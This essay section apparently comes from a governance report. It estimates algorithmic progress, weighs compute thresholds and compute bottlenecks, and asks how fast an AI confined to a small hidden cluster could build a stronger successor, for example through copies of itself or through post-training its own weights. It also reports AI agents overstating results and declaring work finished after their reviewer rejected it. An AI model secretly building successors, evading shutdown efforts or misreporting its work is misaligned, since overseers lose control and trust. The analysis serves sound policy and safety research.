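The estimate that most others start from comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. It uses *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add weights (*N*) and tokens (*D*):

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*E* is the error that no model can remove, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. Ho's team assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* by a fixed percentage each year, and estimated the percentages that best fitted 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, usually rounded to threefold. The interval corresponds to the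 two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In Epoch AI's 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that the fit wrongly assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, showed that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval for the yearly rate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

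Loss is also some way removed from what people care about, which is whether a model can do a task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale on which GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(*C*) + *b*,

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Meta trained each family of Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, so comparing the sizes gives *k*, which averages about 0.17. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.3 a year. The yearly saving is therefore *e*^(0.3/0.17), or about sixfold. But *k* is hard to pin down from so few models. The Llama 2 family alone implies fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20-fold, and the full range is from 1 to 50.

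The highest estimates come from a simpler comparison. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took a dozen levels of benchmark performance and, for each, drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. On half the lines, the compute needed fell more than 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher's own estimate, which also accounts for earlier research, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

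The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One reason for the highest figure is that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that line's performance level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, a difference too large to come from a week's improvement in methods. Still, leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average only to 44-fold, so these two inefficient models don't explain the whole result.

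In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested where the savings come from by removing one innovation at a time from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations cut compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the tested changes together cut compute 7.9-fold relative to an older type of network, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

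In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han retrained small models with the public recipes and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold, but measured together they saved only 1.57-fold a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates nearly the same savings, 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed, from the winning times in a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible.

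Training costs show a similar trend for small models. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its performance for $73. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes about sixfold of that saving to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100-fold averages slightly less than twofold a year.

### Why the estimates disagree

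| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly saving | Time for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models retrained with old and new recipes and data | 1.57-fold | 15 years |
| Gundlach | Record times in a training contest | 1.6-fold | 15 years |
| Ho's 2024 paper | Loss of 231 models | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
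| Scher | Cheapest model at each benchmark level | 16- to 60-fold | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

The low figures cover only pretraining runs small enough to do on a few chips. They also leave out some of the most valuable data, because Patel and Han used public text and Gundlach's contest held the data constant.

Scher's figures include post-training and *distillation*, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the original's training compute. But someone has to train the stronger model first, and compute estimates normally leave out that training.

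Some of the compute that better algorithms appear to save in training is also used later, when the model runs. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the benchmarks. But it reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run than the older one.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because older methods could soon reach it with a bit more compute. A hard target makes better methods look responsible for all the progress, because older methods might never reach it. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained them with these tests in mind.

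Some claims about algorithmic progress probably count the same gain twice. In 2025 Anthropic's Amodei guessed that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, but Byrnes suspects that this includes work to keep chips busy. If a company buys more chips and its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, engineers may work hard to bring it back to 60%. That restores *u* in the chip formula but doesn't reduce the number of operations the training run needs.

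Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI essay is tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. The width of the interval is more useful than its middle for judging whether a run can be stopped. A planner who counts on six years before a successor fits on 320 chips might have only two.

### Savings that only large runs get

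Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of algorithmic changes and added published figures for some they hadn't tested. Together, these changes cut the compute needed for training about 76-fold. The accepted figure, from Ho's 2024 paper, is a 22,000-fold reduction between 2012 and 2023, nearly 300 times as large.

Their explanation is that some savings grow with the size of the run. The clearest case is the switch, around 2017, from a type of network called the LSTM to the Transformer, which almost all language models now use. Suppose that the removable part of the loss falls as *C*^(−*p*) for an LSTM and as *C*^(−*q*) for a Transformer, with *q* larger than *p*. To match a Transformer trained with *C* FLOP, an LSTM then needs an amount of compute proportional to *C*^(*q*/*p*), so the Transformer's advantage grows as

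*C*^(*q*/*p* − 1).

In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold reduction in compute from switching to an early Transformer. Training also became 3.7 times as efficient when developers corrected their rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. All other improvements together multiplied efficiency by only 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

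A yearly rate of algorithmic progress can reflect growth in model size as well as new algorithms. Byrnes imagines that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If developers had done nothing in those seven years but build bigger models, the usual method would still give tenfold algorithmic progress, or about 40% a year. The rate also depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of increasingly large models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and does not improve when compared with ordinary Transformers.

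One study concludes that companies with large budgets have gained far more from better algorithms than anyone else. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving in compute might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies over a decade.

This would do little to help anyone stop a run on a hidden cluster, because the cluster would be large enough to get most of the Transformer's advantage. Even 320 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, which is a hundred million times the 10¹⁶ in the example and almost 80 times the 2023 budget at which the savings had already reached a factor of thousands.

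The finding matters more for improvements that haven't happened yet. Suppose a new method saves tenfold in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP but only twofold in a run of 10²⁴. The large run already uses 1,000 times as much compute, and the new method would increase its effective advantage to 5,000 times. If governments stopped runs from growing, the part of measured progress that comes purely from growth would stop too. The compute needed for a fixed capability could then fall much more slowly than the recent record suggests.

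It is hard to say how much slower, because the evidence for this effect comes from tiny models with at most 29 million weights. Ho points out that the experiments stayed below 10¹⁸ FLOP. Extending the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means extrapolating more than ten-thousandfold. A conference abstract for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave the total as 6,930-fold, about twice the figure in the current paper. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also shrink the gap. The experiments didn't vary the data, and the history ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

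However, it would be risky to assume that small clusters will miss out on future savings. In the training contest, the savings were slightly larger for models of 124 million weights than for models of 1.5 billion. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selected data helps small models most, because a large model has room to learn from mediocre text too. Much of the selected data is public, so a small group can download it. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale.

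### Matching a model and surpassing it

Scher specifies that the 16- to 60-fold rate applies to catching up, which means reaching a capability that another model already has. Catching up is easier than going first because followers know that the goal is reachable, often know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs.

An AI that wants a successor gains nothing by training a model that only matches it, and distillation won't produce a better one if the AI is already the strongest model available. Distillation could help a weaker AI that has access to a stronger model's answers, or a company or government that has no leading model of its own. Those cases matter, but the slower rates are the relevant ones for a successor to a frontier model.

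The formula from the benchmark study gives a rough estimate of the difference. Cutting compute tenfold lowers capability by about 0.39 points, and better methods add about 0.3 points a year. The table below starts from a leading model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its last column adds 0.55 points, which is what leading models gained in a year and is close to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

| Compute available for the run | Time until it matches today's leading model | Time until it is 0.55 points better |
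|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Already better | 11 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Now | 1.9 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.9 years | 5.8 years |

Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain from better methods is between 0.1 and 0.5 points. The times in the table would be about three times longer at the low end and about 40% shorter at the high end. A successor only slightly better than its builder would arrive soon after one that matched it. The table also assumes that research continues at its recent pace. A ban could slow that pace, and AI researchers could speed it up if they can find better methods without more chips.

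Anyone with a large cluster can use the same methods. In the four and a half years that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need to pass today's frontier by one step, companies with growing clusters would have moved four or five steps ahead, so the hidden successor would be weaker than its opponents' models. But a ban on large runs would remove this protection. If everyone else stayed at today's level, the first model past it would be the most capable in the world, even if it took years to train on modest hardware.

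For a sanctioned or hijacked run, better methods mainly make the time condition harder to meet. After a year of tenfold progress, the 26-day run at Colossus 2 could be replaced by one that produces an equally capable model in under three days. With threefold progress, it would take about nine. In either case, a court order that takes two weeks would arrive after the run had finished. Owners of large clusters therefore have the most to gain from a new method and need the fastest means of stopping.

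### Whether compute says anything about capability

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, raised the more basic objection that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do and how dangerous it is. She argued that small models often beat larger ones, and that the relationship changes so fast that a fixed limit will soon be set at the wrong level.

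The amount of compute used to train a model does not reliably indicate its capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on the MMLU test. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week apart, reached similar capability with very different amounts of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari points out that this assumes the threshold separates high-risk models from the rest and will keep doing so, and calls both assumptions problematic.

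Supporters of limits on compute concede part of this. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a pretraining run is only "sometimes a proxy for risk". They would prefer an agreement that restricts dangerous systems directly, perhaps by requiring an approved argument that each project is safe, but they think researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to work out how countries would verify such an agreement. In the meantime, inspectors can measure compute.

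Training compute also predicts capability better than Hooker's examples suggest, as long as the methods stay the same. Within each Llama family, the models trained with more compute scored higher, and scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Most of the striking exceptions compare models from different years or companies, so they reflect algorithmic progress or one company being ahead of another.

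Judging whether a run can be stopped requires knowing the smallest amount of compute that could produce a successor, not how models rank by compute. A wasteful developer who uses ten times that minimum is only easier to find. Hooker's objection still applies to estimates of the minimum, because an efficient developer could need much less compute than the last leading model took, and outsiders would have trouble knowing how much less. Post-training can increase the error by adding capability that the pretraining total doesn't reflect.

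A limit meant to keep a given capability out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve, as Barnett argues. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within two years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it would have to fall to 10²³, which 32 H100s can do in 90 days. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the largest models of the day.

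## Whether AI can find better algorithms without more hardware

The measured rates of algorithmic progress come from years when people did nearly all the research. An AI that can't get more chips could have many copies of itself look for algorithms that need fewer, which might shorten a six-year wait to one year. The extreme case is a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without additional hardware.

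Skeptics answer that research uses hardware too. Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works without training a model with it, and such experiments already take most of the research compute at leading companies. If a million automated researchers share one cluster, most of them will be waiting to use it. The more the need for experiments slows an AI down, the longer limits on chips could hold back a successor.

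### A formula for the bottleneck

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, states the objection as a production function, a formula that economists use to predict output from inputs:

*Y* = (*a* × *K*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*).

Here *Y* is the pace of research, *K* is the compute available for it, and *L* is the research labor, whether human or AI. Setting today's values of all three to 1 makes *Y* the speed-up compared with today. The weight *a* is then roughly compute's share of the research budget. The exponent *r* describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*,

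*s* = 1/(1 − *r*).

If *s* is below 1, *r* is negative, so *L*^*r* approaches zero as labor grows, and *Y* approaches *a*^(1/*r*) × *K*. With compute fixed, research can therefore speed up by a factor of at most *a*^(1/*r*), no matter how many AI researchers are added.

| Elasticity *s* | Exponent *r* | Speed-up from 10× labor | From 1,000× labor | From unlimited labor | From unlimited labor if *a* is 2/3 |
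|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

All but the last column use Davidson's assumption that *a* is 0.5. He treats *a* as less important than *r*, but it greatly affects the ceiling. If two thirds of the budget goes to compute, which is probably closer to the truth at a leading company, the ceiling at *s* = 0.83 falls from 32 to less than 8.

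Davidson reports that economists' estimates of *r* for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Researchers at Epoch AI have used an estimate from American manufacturing, *s* = 0.7, which gives a ceiling of about six times. Research at that pace would still be very fast. But once research reached its ceiling, progress would gradually slow, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

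### What four companies' spending suggests

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *s* at AI companies. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu collected staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a total of 27 company-years.

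Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. That implies an elasticity of substitution (*s*) of 2.58, which means that labor and compute replace each other easily and a fixed supply of compute would not cap research progress.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the models they aim to improve. They counted how many experiments near the scale of the company's largest models its research compute could run, instead of counting the compute itself. Each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The same data now gave *s* = −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

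If the higher figure is right, a software intelligence explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If *s* is below 1, an explosion would happen only if progress could already accelerate forever with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data can't show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction hardly matters if it stayed the same, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The lower estimate would be affected more, because a fixed fraction implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company had enough compute to run never changed.

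One reason to lean toward the lower estimate anyway is that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the simpler model's answer, which shouldn't have happened if that model were right. Whitfill and Wu have since co-written *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the findings inconclusive.

### The case against a hard limit

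Davidson thinks the estimates from other industries make compute look like more of a bottleneck than it is. They come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would raise it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times.

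Davidson also argues that algorithmic progress depends on how many experiments researchers can run, and that hardware doesn't fix this number, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that only experiments near the scale of frontier models count, and that these need more compute as models grow. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

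That is good evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, in which *s* is close to zero, but weaker evidence against milder versions. The number of researchers rose over the same decade, and Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the measured progress to the growth of training runs. That growth would stop on fixed hardware.

Finally, Davidson finds the implied ceilings too low to believe. He is confident that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress more than tenfold by designing better experiments, stopping the bad ones early, and learning from smaller ones. Some improvements, such as better scaffolding, may need few large experiments. He concludes that *r* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32-fold or higher if *a* is 0.5. This range is an informed judgment based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has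 measured *r*.

He puts the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. After a gain that large, four H100s could match GPT-6 Astra's training run in 90 days, so any control method that depends on finding large clusters would have failed within the year.

### Whether progress would feed on itself

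Even without a ceiling, AI research could speed up once and then slow down as ideas got harder to find. The acceleration sustains itself only if doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated this return in several ways in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates were above the threshold when they measured effort by the number of published papers. When they instead used OpenAI's growth in compute and staff since late 2022, their figures implied that doubling effort multiplies efficiency by slightly less than two.

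These returns assume that labor and compute grow together. If only AI labor grows, only labor's contribution to research effort increases. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes about two thirds of the research budget. Even if *s* is 1, so that there is no ceiling, fixed compute then cuts the returns to a third, which puts all of their estimates below the threshold. They don't consider this result firm, because the returns are very uncertain and nobody has tested the model on such rapid growth. They would prefer an experiment that gives research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measures how much each team discovers.

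Cunningham and colleagues asked instead how much better AI must make research for the acceleration to sustain itself. They measured capability on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores and arrived at this condition:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

A model gains 6.5 index points when its effective training compute rises 2.7-fold. The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. Each extra index point must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

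Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider that figure very likely too high, and the best available estimate of the real gain is 9%. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself. It seemed to be getting stronger, though, because the benefit of AI coding tools was close to zero in early 2025 and Anthropic's best model had improved by 16 points since then.

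The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed. Ho's best guess in 2026 was tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still grows threefold a year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. The reported gain already exceeds that. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which figures matter than for ruling out an acceleration.

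*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the question open. It models when AI can take over the thinking in AI research, but explicitly excludes the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training stops the process.

### Which past discoveries needed large clusters

Another approach is to look at how much hardware researchers used to develop the methods that AI developers rely on today. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions of these models. He chose the two models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described them in detail.

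For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP in all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. An innovation can score low on one measure and high on the other. For example, ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's data among many chips, took almost no computation to develop because it doesn't change the mathematical result and needs only short tests. But its developers ran those tests on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible total computation.

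The experiments behind the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips from 2016. One H100 could repeat them all in a little over a day. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the switch to the Transformer accounts for the largest part of the compute savings they could explain, so an important discovery can take little compute.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a legal cap on compute. About half would have been possible if no project could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half if each project were limited to eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American controls on chip exports are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

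The true effect of a cap could be larger or smaller:

- The papers report mainly the experiments that worked, so the real cost of each discovery was higher.
- Some methods that looked good in a small test needed much bigger tests before anyone would rely on them in a large run, and Barnett often didn't count those.
- The list leaves out post-training and anything that closed companies keep secret.
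- Researchers who faced a cap would look for cheaper experiments, run slower hardware for longer, and choose ideas that pay off at small scale.

Some innovations also saved far more compute than others, so half of the innovations may account for much more or less than half of the progress. Barnett suggests measuring the value of each innovation as well as the compute needed to develop it, which would show whether the half that needed more compute matters more.

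His data also suggest that caps would have more effect in the future. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the amount used to develop one grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, developing a typical innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, equivalent to running 320 H100s for 90 days, and the hardware used would typically be about 1,000 H100s. But the trend partly reflects how much hardware researchers had available, so it may overstate how much they will need.

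### How well AI does research so far

A researcher who chooses experiments well is less limited by compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. In each of eight research tasks, one AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts tried the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the paper compared the models with the best human attempt.

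Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

In the production function, this kind of skill has the same effect as more compute. A researcher who gets 2.3 times as much out of each experiment is equivalent to one with 2.3 times the hardware, which raises a ceiling of 32 to about 74. This supports Davidson's point that the number of useful experiments can grow while the hardware stays the same.

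The result has two limitations. The quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of compute, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four tasks are too few for a statistically significant result.

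The models' ideas weren't very original either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the research literature. But it also found none among the human submissions. The lack of inventions may therefore be due to tasks that reward careful tuning, and 40 hours on one chip is little time to invent something.

Longer projects give more reason to doubt AI's originality. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding more, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Prime Intellect ran similar tests of newer models without internet access, and none of the runs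 produced a fundamentally new method.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a more direct test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* In it, two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could invent one.

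AI agents also manage their budgets badly. R&D World reported on a test of open-ended research in which GPT-5.6 Sol spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with about 100 hours left. Another agent declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work. An AI with a small cluster would have to be much more careful, because it couldn't buy more experiments.

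Choosing what to work on may be harder still. Anthropic asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and Anthropic's estimate of 77% for another human researcher. Safety proposals are a special case, and even experts often disagree about them, but TasteVal doesn't cover choosing what to work on.

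### What the companies report

Leading companies have the most relevant experience because they already use many AI agents in real research. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human research labor. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, which had risen to $2,400 by the time of the company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in March and 46% in October.

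OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its compute grew significantly over the same period, so the increase isn't evidence against a compute bottleneck. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as AI removes other bottlenecks.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the company's usual trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help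 in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

Neither company has tried to make progress with a fixed stock of chips. Their reports show that AI can greatly increase research labor, but not how far that labor can replace hardware. DeepMind's experience suggests that having AI write a lot of code doesn't necessarily speed up progress.

### What an AI on a small cluster could do

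An AI confined to a small cluster would be short of labor as well as experiments, because running copies of itself to do research also takes chips. At a few dozen chips per copy, 320 H100s could run about ten copies of a leading model, with nothing left over for experiments. A cluster of 40,000 H100s could run roughly a thousand copies. An AI with copies running elsewhere could have more labor.

The production function can give a rough upper limit on what such a cluster could achieve. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s for research and development. The lower rows of the table compare the two clusters with a developer that has that much computing power and its present staff. These rows are calculated with *a* at 0.5 and, generously, unlimited labor for the AI.

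| | 320 H100s | 40,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one experiment with 1% of the compute of Astra's run | 2.5 years | 1 week |
| Fastest pace of research if *s* is 0.5 | 1/1,400 of the developer's | 1/11 of the developer's |
| Fastest pace of research if *s* is 0.83 | 1/85 of the developer's | 1.5 times the developer's |
| Fastest pace of research if *s* is above 1 | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

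If useful experiments have to be run at close to frontier scale, an AI with 320 chips could discover very little by itself, because testing a single idea would take years. Limits on chips would then slow the search for better algorithms as well as the final training run, and most of any reduction in the hardware needed for a successor would come from other people's research. An AI with 40,000 chips would be slower than a leading company but could still test about fifty ideas a year at 1% of Astra's scale.

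If small experiments are informative but compute still sets a ceiling, the two clusters pose very different risks. The smaller one would remain far behind any large developer, but the larger one, with enough sufficiently good AI researchers, could in principle keep up with a company that has 22 times as many chips. At *a* = 2/3, it would progress at only about a third of the company's pace. TasteVal suggests that an AI that chose its experiments better than people do could raise all of these limits.

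If labor can fully replace experiments, a small cluster does not guarantee slow progress. Each improvement in efficiency would let the same chips run more copies of the AI, and those copies could look for the next improvement. Progress would start slowly with ten copies, but a limit of 320 chips might not hold it back for the years that past rates of progress imply. Tests of AI's originality so far suggest this is unlikely for 2026 models, but they are weaker evidence about later models because efficiency on TasteVal has been doubling every three months.

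None of these limits applies to discoveries made elsewhere. If large developers keep doing research and publish their methods or fail to protect them, the AI on the small cluster doesn't need to repeat the experiments. A description of a new method fits in a short file, so an AI with 320 chips could use a method that took a company a million chips to find.

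## Making an existing model stronger without a new pretraining run

An AI with 320 H100s can't pretrain a frontier model in any reasonable time. But if it has the weights of one, perhaps its own, it can try to build on them. It can train the model further, train a model on another model's outputs, write better software around it, or let it compute for longer on each task. Companies use all four methods, often together. The methods need very different amounts of hardware, and some only improve the same model's results without producing a successor.

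### Counting gains in pretraining compute

Researchers compare these improvements by asking how much extra pretraining would have helped as much. Suppose a model that took *C* FLOP to train gets a certain score, and an improvement raises that score. If a model without the improvement would need *C*′ FLOP to reach the higher score, the *compute-equivalent gain* is

gain = *C*′ / *C*.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated this gain for methods that were then new. One method produced Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On questions about facts, math and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

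| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
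| Scaffolding (an agent called LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times higher |
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a math test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |

The InstructGPT row shows the weakness of the measure. Pretraining makes a model better at nearly everything, while most of these methods help with a few skills, so a gain of 20 on one test improves a model much less overall than 20 times the pretraining would. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, had little confidence in any single figure, and didn't know how much the methods would achieve together.

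The table is now mainly of historical interest. Leading models already use tools and reason step by step, so adding these methods would not produce the same gains again.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In 2023, fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For a model that took 10²⁷ FLOP to pretrain, 1% is 10²⁵ FLOP, which 3,200 H100s can supply in 90 days. Post-training now uses much more compute because of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that works, so the model can learn strategies that aren't in its training data.

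OpenAI's models are the best evidence that strengthening an existing model can produce a successor. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so eighteen months of gains came from post-training alone. On Epoch AI's capability index, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 four months later. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, that gain equals about a doubling of effective training compute. If o1 had done the post-training itself, it would have produced its successor, o3, and there would have been no new pretraining run to stop.

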